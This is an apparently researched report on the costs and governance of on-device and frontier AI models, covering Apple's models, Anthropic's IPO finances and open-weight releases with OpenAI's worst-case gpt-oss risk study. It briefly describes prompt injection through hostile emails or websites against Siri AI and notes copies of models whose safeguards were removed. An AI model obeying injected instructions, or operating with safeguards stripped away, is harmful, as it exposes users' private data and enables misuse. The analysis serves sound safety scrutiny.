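Demand for data centres made running models on phones more expensive in 2026. Three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones and servers. They have moved capacity towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, leaving less for consumer devices. According to The Tech Portal's *Apple stock falls nearly 4% as Ternus guides down Q3'26 margin* (2026), Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 20% in the third quarter, and the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth.

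Apple raised the prices of several Macs and iPads in June and of iPhones in September, when the year-old iPhone 17 went up by $100. Even so, the company expected its gross margin to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46% in the December quarter. It attributed the drop mainly to memory costs, but also to the cost of Siri AI. The Indian Express' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* adds that Apple's purchasing commitments grew by $33 billion in three months as it tried to secure supplies.

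Extra memory for a local model raises the cost of every phone, even if its owner never uses the model. The shortage therefore weakens Apple's cost advantage just as its models grow. Apple can respond by compressing models further, which would explain its reported interest in Bonsai 27B, or by keeping more of a model in flash storage, as AFM 3 Core Advanced does. It could also send more requests to servers and charge for them.

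Android phones face the same limit. Google's on-device model, Gemini Nano, runs inside an Android system service called AICore, so apps can share one copy. The survey *On-Device Language Models* (2024) describes the model as distilled from larger Gemini models and stored with 4-bit weights. Patel and Singh report that flagship Android phones could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at that precision by 2026, which means about 2 GB of weights. Google has less control over the hardware than Apple because other companies make most Android phones and decide how much memory to install. Google also sells frontier models, so an answer on the phone may replace one it could have charged for.

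### The false news summaries

The most public failure of Apple's on-device AI involved notification summaries, one of its simplest features. Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, could condense several notifications into one line. In December 2024, shortly after the feature reached Britain, a summary of BBC News alerts included a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Mangione was alive and in custody, and the BBC complained to Apple. An earlier summary of New York Times alerts had included a false report that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was under arrest, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant.

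More errors followed in January 2025. One summary called the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final, and another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The summaries appeared beside the publisher's icon, so readers could easily mistake them for the publisher's own words.

Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. On 16 January it suspended them for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, which reached the public on 27 January. It also put the remaining summaries in italics. In September 2025, iOS 26 brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might change the meaning of a headline.

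A small model made these errors without any attacker's involvement. It had to shorten text that was already very short, and it added a connection that the headlines did not support. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but even a rare error reaches many people when a feature runs on millions of phones. If 100 million phones each showed ten summaries a day and one in 100,000 was seriously wrong, people would see 10,000 seriously wrong summaries a day.

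Apple was able to withdraw the feature, but the public release came more than six weeks after the BBC's complaint, and the change reached only people who installed the update. Readers and publishers spotted the errors because they could compare the summaries with the original headlines, but nobody outside a family could check a misleading summary of its private messages in this way.

### What privacy on the phone does not protect

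When the on-device model processes a message, Apple does not need to receive it. This protects users from data breaches at a provider, staff who might look at their conversations, and authorities who might request those conversations from a provider. But apps that use the model can still send prompts and answers to their developers.

An assistant that can act also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a hostile email or website contains instructions that the model mistakes for the user's own. Siri AI can read messages and emails, and Apple says it will be able to change compromised passwords by visiting websites and logging in. An attacker could use the assistant to get private data, even if the model ran entirely on the phone. Apple's 2025 report lists prompt injection among the risks the company works on, but The Decoder notes that Apple has not said how reliably the password feature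 works.

Apple kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Apple says the law would force it to give any rival assistant the same access to messages, files and purchases. It presents this as a security problem, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

### Children, vulnerable users and older phones

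Apple's usage terms allow it to restrict some features by age. The on-device model is also less suited than a large chatbot to long emotional conversations, because its context window holds only about 4,000 tokens. But a developer could build a companion app on it. If a teenager then described plans for self-harm, the filters on the phone might block a harmful answer, but Apple would not know about the conversation and could not contact anyone.

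Some protections work locally. On children's accounts, iPhones can check photos in Messages for nudity, blur them and offer advice, without sending the photos to Apple. This helps less when an adult has persuaded the child to ignore the advice.

Owners of phones with less memory get less of the privacy that on-device processing provides. AFM 3 Core Advanced needs 12 GB of memory, so it runs on the iPhone 17 Pro and the iPhone Air but not on the standard iPhone 17 or the iPhone 16 Pro Max. The Decoder reports that many features on phones that can't run the model are available only through Private Cloud Compute, with a longer delay. Owners of these phones therefore depend more on an internet connection and on features that Apple plans to ration.

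Apple agreed to a $250 million settlement with Americans who bought iPhones between June 2024 and March 2025, after it advertised Siri features and then failed to deliver them. A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in May 2026, according to aicentral, and Apple denied wrongdoing.

### Governing a model without reading prompts

Apple does most of its safety work before anyone uses the model. It filters unsafe material out of the training data, trains the model to handle sensitive requests carefully, and pays testers to look for failures in each language. According to its 2025 report, Apple sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, which guide both training and testing.

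On the phone, separate guardrail models check the main model's input and output. Apple can also add specific words to an override list. A slur in a prompt might then trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from making a custom emoji. Apps that use the framework get a basic version of these guardrails, and Apple's rules forbid developers from circumventing them. If an app breaks the rules, Apple can remove it from the App Store.

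Operating-system updates let Apple replace the model and its filters together. They also create work for developers, who must train a new custom adapter for each version of the model. Between updates, Apple learns about problems mainly from tests, press reports and users who choose to send feedback, for example by tapping "thumbs down" on an image.

The usage terms also allow Apple to suspend access for abusive or illegal use, which it may judge by the volume, frequency and pattern of requests. This is practical on servers, where Apple has to count requests to enforce a daily limit, but of little use for a model that runs offline without usage limits.

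Apple has given up the ability to see misuse of its 3-billion-parameter model, but this adds little to the risk of serious crime. In Apple's own comparison at full precision, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B scored 75.1 on MMLU and Apple's model scored 67.9. Anyone can download Qwen-3-4B and train away its refusals, so a criminal has no reason to work around Apple's filters. The lack of visibility matters more for ordinary errors, such as false summaries or bad advice to a distressed user, because Apple cannot count how often they happen.

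Apple could make the phone report such cases, but that would undermine the privacy it is selling. In 2021 it proposed that iPhones compare photos with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, and alert the company after a certain number of matches. Security researchers objected that governments could demand the same scanning for political material. They had a good point, since a reporting system built for one kind of content can find another if its list is changed. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Anonymous counts of blocked requests would be less intrusive, but they would miss every harmful answer the filters failed to recognise.

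The balance is less favourable for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which Subramanya told CNBC was comparable in quality to Google's frontier models. Apple controls the model and its filters, as providers usually do, but if Private Cloud Compute works as promised, Apple keeps no prompts to search afterwards. Someone who split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests would have to get each one past the filters, but investigators could not later connect the requests.

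## Anthropic and the cost of selling frontier models to businesses

Apple can give its on-device model away because it sells the phone. Anthropic sells little besides access to its Claude models, mostly to businesses, and has to pay for the data centres that run them. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus shows what a company selling frontier models earns, spends and has committed to spend later.

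### Revenue, computing costs and losses

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Computing is its largest cost, both for training new models and for answering customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company's filing also gives a third-quarter figure of $9.9 billion.

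In the table below, the computing cost for 2025 comes from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and the quarterly costs come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 |
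| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

The ratio worsened in the last quarter because demand exceeded the computing Anthropic had under long-term contracts. The company said it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice and at much higher prices (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Together these turned an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

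Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94 billion of it came from notes that some investors could convert into shares. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that these notes became more valuable when Anthropic's valuation rose, and that accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss although it had spent no cash. Over the same nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

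### Promises to spend $895 billion

Anthropic roughly covers its present running costs, so the financial risk is mostly in the future. By early November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of 30 September. Sacra puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion. That leaves an average of $116 billion a year after the first twelve months, almost three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter.

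Anthropic may not have to pay the whole amount. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* counts at least $417 billion of commitments made since late 2025, and notes that including cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double the total. But the sums promised to single suppliers are still large. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes several agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At $9.3 billion a quarter, they would cost nearly as much as all the computing Anthropic used between July and September.

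Anthropic signs such contracts early because data centres are expensive and slow to build. A typical one-gigawatt site needs $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic therefore has to commit to spending based on a guess about demand years ahead, while most of its customers make no similar commitment to buy. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than 2% of what it had agreed to spend.

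The money Anthropic raised in its stock market listing gives it more time to meet its commitments. Before the listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the first year's commitments almost twice. In the listing, the largest on record, investors paid $81.3 billion for shares priced at $83. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion privately. The shares closed the first day at about $97.

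Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, they could lose money on their shares, contracts and sales at the same time. TechCentral.ie reports that the International Monetary Fund has warned about such linked investments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* found that lenders had also provided nearly $50 billion of debt behind a data-centre plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

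A compact model costs very little to train by comparison. Meta reported using 1.3 million hours of H100 time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $2.6 million, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing every 35 minutes in the third quarter. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic's spending includes research and running models for customers, while Meta's figure covers only the training run. A compact model distilled from a larger one also benefits from the money spent on the larger one. Still, a university or medium-sized company could afford $2.6 million, while very few organisations could sign even one of Anthropic's contracts.

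### Who buys Claude, and why

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months and together provided 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each, while some 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230. The company has become less dependent on its largest customers. Two provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, but it took five to provide about the same share in the first nine months of 2026. Many large customers have no long-term contract, so they can cut their spending or leave.

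Usage fees make up 79% of revenue and subscriptions the rest. A customer that gives Claude longer tasks therefore pays more, even with the same number of employees. Coding agents produce much of this growth in spending, because a single job can involve reading a large body of code, editing it and running tests over and over. Compact models are weakest at this kind of work, as Bonsai's losses on tool use showed.

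Customers also move quickly to better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports. This may be partly because Anthropic makes its newest models the default, but it also fits the view that businesses pay for the latest capabilities.

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Since staff have to check the work of even the best models, one that makes fewer mistakes can save more in staff time than it costs in fees.

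Businesses also buy things that have little to do with the model's ability. Anthropic offers security controls and administration tools, and a customer can buy Claude through a cloud provider it already uses. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that runs its own model has to employ people to keep it working, and it usually has nobody else to hold responsible when the model fails. How much liability a provider accepts depends on the contract, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

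Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that safety helps sell models because businesses want ones they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a bank or a hospital, where one misbehaving agent could do expensive damage.

### Cheaper models, mostly on servers

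The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in autumn 2026, a drop of 97%, with the price halving a little more often than every five months. The newest models are still expensive because their ability is new. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

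Several companies have turned to cheaper models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The financial company Revolut has reportedly cut its coding costs by 90%, and the software company SAP has reportedly substituted cheaper models as well. Savings like Revolut's are hard to interpret from outside, since a company can also lower its bill by sending fewer requests or giving the models easier tasks.

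Open-weight models reportedly handle 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers choose among many models. On Vercel, a similar platform, they processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel, so customers must have paid at least roughly twice as much per word for Claude as for other models on average. Open models seem to have taken over much of the routine, high-volume work, while Anthropic kept the work for which customers will pay a high price. Developers who use these platforms can switch models easily, so the figures probably overstate how far other businesses have moved to open models.

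Very little of the shift away from Claude is to models that run on phones or laptops. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, enough to fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. Businesses that replace Claude with such a model rent it from a hosting company, so they still pay for a model that runs in a data centre. Fireworks, for example, offers Kimi K3 on American servers and promises to keep none of the data. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model.

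Anthropic also faces competition unrelated to open models. According to a report that Sacra cites, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Lower prices have reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. An analyst at Morningstar told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. The risk for Anthropic is that usage slows while prices keep falling, because its computing contracts will cost the same regardless.

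### When a graphics card pays for itself

A business or an individual could avoid fees by running a compact model on a graphics card. Whether that saves money depends mainly on how many hours a day the card is in use.

Suppose someone buys an RTX 5090 at its 2025 launch price of about $2,000, already owns the rest of the computer and uses the card for three years. The card draws 575 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card runs Google's Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits and produces an assumed 60 tokens a second, somewhat more than half the maximum that the card's memory bandwidth allows. Generating a million tokens then takes 4.6 hours and uses 40 cents' worth of electricity.

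cost per million tokens = price of the card ÷ millions of tokens produced in its lifetime + electricity

| Use per day | Tokens in three years | Card, per million tokens | Card and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 59 million | $33.82 | $34.22 |
| 1 hour | 237 million | $8.46 | $8.86 |
| 8 hours | 1.9 billion | $1.06 | $1.46 |
| 24 hours | 5.7 billion | $0.35 | $0.75 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $10 per million output tokens. Each million tokens produced at home saves $9.60 after electricity, so the card pays for itself after about 208 million tokens, or 53 minutes of work a day. If the memory shortage doubled the card's price, the card would have to work 1 hour and 46 minutes a day to pay for itself. The example leaves out the $2 Anthropic charges per million input tokens. Including it would make the card pay for itself sooner.

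So far the example assumes that Gemma does the job as well as Sonnet. If Gemma instead needs two attempts for each of Sonnet's, the buyer still breaks even at about 217 million useful tokens, because extra attempts cost only electricity, but the card has to run for nearly two hours a day to produce them. If Gemma needs about 13 attempts, the card would have to run day and night for three years to break even.

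Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose a task needs 20,000 tokens, and Sonnet completes it 80% of the time and Gemma 40%. Sonnet's tokens cost 20 cents per attempt and Gemma's about one cent. If an employee on $60 an hour needs five minutes to check each attempt, each check costs $5. A successful result then costs an average of $6.50 with Sonnet and about $12.50 with Gemma. If software can check the answers, as tests do for some code, Gemma is much cheaper.

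Some hosted models also cost less than Sonnet. A hosting company can serve many customers from the same chips at once, which lowers the cost of each answer. If Morningstar's 50 cents refers to a million tokens, the usual unit, the card saves only 10 cents per million. It would need to produce 20 billion tokens to pay for itself, more than three times what it could produce in three years. An office with many simultaneous users could narrow the gap by processing their requests together. Someone who already owns a gaming card pays only for electricity. Otherwise, the better reasons to buy a card are privacy, offline use and freedom from a provider's rules.

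### Supervising a few large companies

These costs limit how many companies can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* identifies five labs that led in computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Some people see this concentration as an advantage for safety. A government can inspect five companies and their data centres far more easily than it can monitor millions of graphics card owners. Companies with billions in revenue can also pay for guards, security engineers, outside testing and teams that look for misuse.

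The prospectus contains some evidence for this view. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer whose model people run on their own machines could not make such an estimate. But the estimate also shows a conflict of interest. Those customers paid Anthropic $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and closing their accounts would cost the company money it needs for its computing contracts.

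Supervising five companies would also miss models released by others. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in mid-2026, and anyone with enough money can rent servers to run them. Supporters of supervision can answer that four months is long enough to learn what a new model makes possible and warn the people it could harm. Their argument depends on the companies sharing what they find and governments acting quickly.

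### Concentrated power and pressure for speed

The companies that are easy to supervise are also very powerful. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Anthropic's decisions about what Claude may do, who gets the strongest version and what it costs affect all these customers. If AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI, a company with a small lead could extend that lead. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

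Few people control these decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share that gives the seven founders together 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Mowshowitz concludes from the original filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

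Competition partly limits this power. TechCentral.ie notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long, and the Spellbook case shows that a customer can leave. Open-weight models are another alternative, but the largest ones still need a data centre, so a customer who avoids depending on Anthropic may end up depending on Amazon or another cloud company. Wider access also gives the same abilities to people who would misuse them. The argument over concentration therefore depends partly on whether abuse by a few controlling companies is more dangerous than misuse by a larger number of people whom nobody can stop.

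The founders' control can also protect safety decisions from shareholders who want faster growth. Without that protection, shareholders could more easily replace a board that delayed a profitable model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Although one share carries 50.1% of the vote, Anthropic still needs investors' money for data centres. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu says that Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that AI's abilities could outpace safety. Delay is expensive because the company relies on new models, and it concedes in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious rivals.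 Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

Anthropic can reply that it can keep selling its existing models during a delay, and that it went public with enough cash to cover more than a year of commitments. It could probably afford to hold back one model for several months in 2027. Holding back a model will become harder as more of its contracts begin and its annual bill passes $100 billion, unless revenue grows with it.

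## Why OpenAI, Google and Meta release the weights of compact models

Anthropic charges for access to Claude and keeps the model's weights private. OpenAI, Google and Meta have closed models too, but they also let anyone download some of their smaller ones. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and Google offers the Gemma 4 family. A company can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so it has to judge the danger before releasing them.

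### The free models and the paid ones

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Only gpt-oss-20b is compact, since gpt-oss-120b needs a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-20b performs about as well as o3-mini, one of the company's small closed models, and gpt-oss-120b comes close to the newer o4-mini.

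Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its closed Muse Spark model. At full precision it would need more than 55 GB, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC*, but Meta also publishes 4-bit versions of 16.8 and 19.7 GB. Meta's download page for these versions, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists a speed of 75 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, or 233 with a small "drafter" model that proposes blocks of tokens for the main model to check.

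| Model | Parameters | Intended hardware | Stated purpose | Closed models from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion, 3.6 billion active | Devices with 16 GB of memory | On-device use and quick experiments | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion, 5.1 billion active | One 80 GB data-centre card | Reasoning and agents on a customer's own servers | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 |
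| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | Laptops | Local agents, coding, dictation and editing | Gemini |
| Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | A Mac or PC with 24 or 32 GB of graphics memory | Local agents and coding | Muse Spark |

OpenAI and Meta both chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. The developer Willison (2026) welcomed the licence in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as an improvement on those of Meta's older Llama models.

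Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Muse Glimmer the best model of its size, but in Meta's own results it beat Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind Bonsai, on only 12 of 22 ability tests. Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the independent Artificial Analysis index places it slightly below Qwen.

### What the companies gain

Giving away a compact model costs a large AI company little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours to train, and the smaller one almost ten times fewer. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $4.2 million for the larger model and roughly $500,000 for the smaller.

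The companies also lose few sales of their best models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, and gpt-oss-20b scores about 13 points lower on Epoch's index. Businesses that pay for the newest abilities, as most of Anthropic's customers do, would not accept a model that far behind. OpenAI was more likely to lose sales of cheaper models such as o4-mini. In the gpt-oss announcement, OpenAI recommends its paid service to anyone who needs images, built-in tools or close integration with its other products.

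A free model can lead developers to a company's paid models. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with its commercial models' programming interface, so a developer can start on a laptop and later switch to a paid model with few changes. This does little to keep developers with OpenAI, because competitors copy the interface. Google offers a tool that runs Gemma 4 12B behind an OpenAI-compatible interface, which makes switching to Google just as easy. Google also builds the model into its own Mac apps, including one for dictation and editing that works offline.

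Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so cheaper AI hurts it less than it hurts companies that sell access to models. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta hoped to meet demand for models that run on people's own devices, at a time when businesses were worried about AI bills and security incidents.

All three companies compete with free Chinese models. If no good American model is available to download, developers will build on Qwen, as Airbnb and PrismML did. Zuckerberg complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign developers do, and asked the government to loosen those restrictions. OpenAI said that open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails".

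Zuckerberg also argues that a few companies should not control superintelligence, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. This argument suits Meta, which is behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but concentration of power is a real drawback of the frontier business.

### What researchers and users gain

Researchers who download a model's weights can run experiments that are impossible through a provider's interface. Kaya could reverse the rounding errors in a compressed model only because he could change its weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. OpenAI says it did not directly train the intermediate reasoning of gpt-oss to look acceptable, because such training could make the reasoning less useful for detecting deception and misuse.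 Outside researchers can test this on the model. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss.

Users can adapt an open-weight model to needs its developer neglected. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-20b averaged 75.7% at its highest reasoning effort but scored 50.1% in Yoruba. A Nigerian university could train the model on more Yoruba text without asking OpenAI. OpenAI's early partners, including the telecoms company Orange, explored fine-tuning the gpt-oss models on specialised data and running them on their own premises.

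OpenAI also sees a use for these models in global health, where money is short and privacy matters. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic conversations about health, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6, almost as high as o3. The compact gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5, so a clinic that can afford only a laptop would have to use a much weaker model. OpenAI says neither model replaces a medical professional.

Open weights make users independent of the developer only for the version they already have. Meta released its Llama models openly, turned to closed models after reorganising its AI work, and then returned to open ones with Muse Glimmer. While Meta's new models were closed, companies that had built on Llama could keep using it, but they had to look elsewhere for a better open model.

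### Why a release cannot be undone

A model's weights are ordinary files, and the software that runs them needs no account, internet connection or permission from the developer. The developer therefore cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that after a release it cannot revoke access or add protections against a determined attacker.

Altered copies spread as easily as the originals. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Muse Glimmer's compressed versions were downloaded more than 136,000 times in one month, and Meta has no way of knowing what most of the people who downloaded them did with them.

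A mistake in testing is therefore permanent too. Released weights can become more useful to an attacker as people write better software for running agents. But an old model adds less danger once better ones are available and defenders have fixed the flaws it could find.

Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses. A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. That would preserve some control, but the model would need a connection to those servers for every answer, which many people choose a compact model to avoid.

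### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. For earlier releases, including Gemma and Llama models, developers had estimated harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Refusal rates are a poor measure of harm when attackers can change the model. OpenAI's researchers therefore altered copies of gpt-oss to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

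The study tested only gpt-oss-120b. The compact gpt-oss-20b is weaker on most ability tests, so the results probably overstate what it could do, although the study did not check this.

OpenAI calls its threshold for serious concern "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

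In biology, the altered copy scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on that kind of knowledge, so the two were practically level. On four tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the altered copy scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

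In cybersecurity, the alterations barely helped, and gpt-oss never beat o3. No model succeeded without hints on the hardest tests, which required carrying out several steps of an attack on a simulated computer network. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and stopped too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them. On most biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The researchers altered gpt-oss to make it more dangerous but did not do the same to the other open models, which made gpt-oss look somewhat worse by comparison. But they used little training data and simple agent software, and most of the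 tests used harmless substitutes for real attacks.

Outside experts reviewed the method. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether to release the model. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight.

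METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, but not how close o3 was to High capability. The review also did not cover the possibility that a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up in METR's example, would retrain the model for legitimate work and release the improved version to everyone.

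In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for measuring gpt-oss against a "moving target", using its own framework and without external oversight. The last point is a little unfair given METR's review, though METR had no power to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable study.

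### What Google and Meta tested

Google's announcement of Gemma 4 12B to developers describes its use for coding, dictation and local agents but does not discuss misuse. Companies do not normally publish safety tests in such announcements, so the omission is weak evidence about what testing Google did. Meta published some biology and chemistry results for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which it used as a comparison for Muse Glimmer.

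| Test, % correct | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

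Meta rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" after these and other tests. It gave the same rating for cybersecurity and loss of control without testing the model for those risks, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. In its model card, Meta reports no tests of altered copies like those OpenAI ran.

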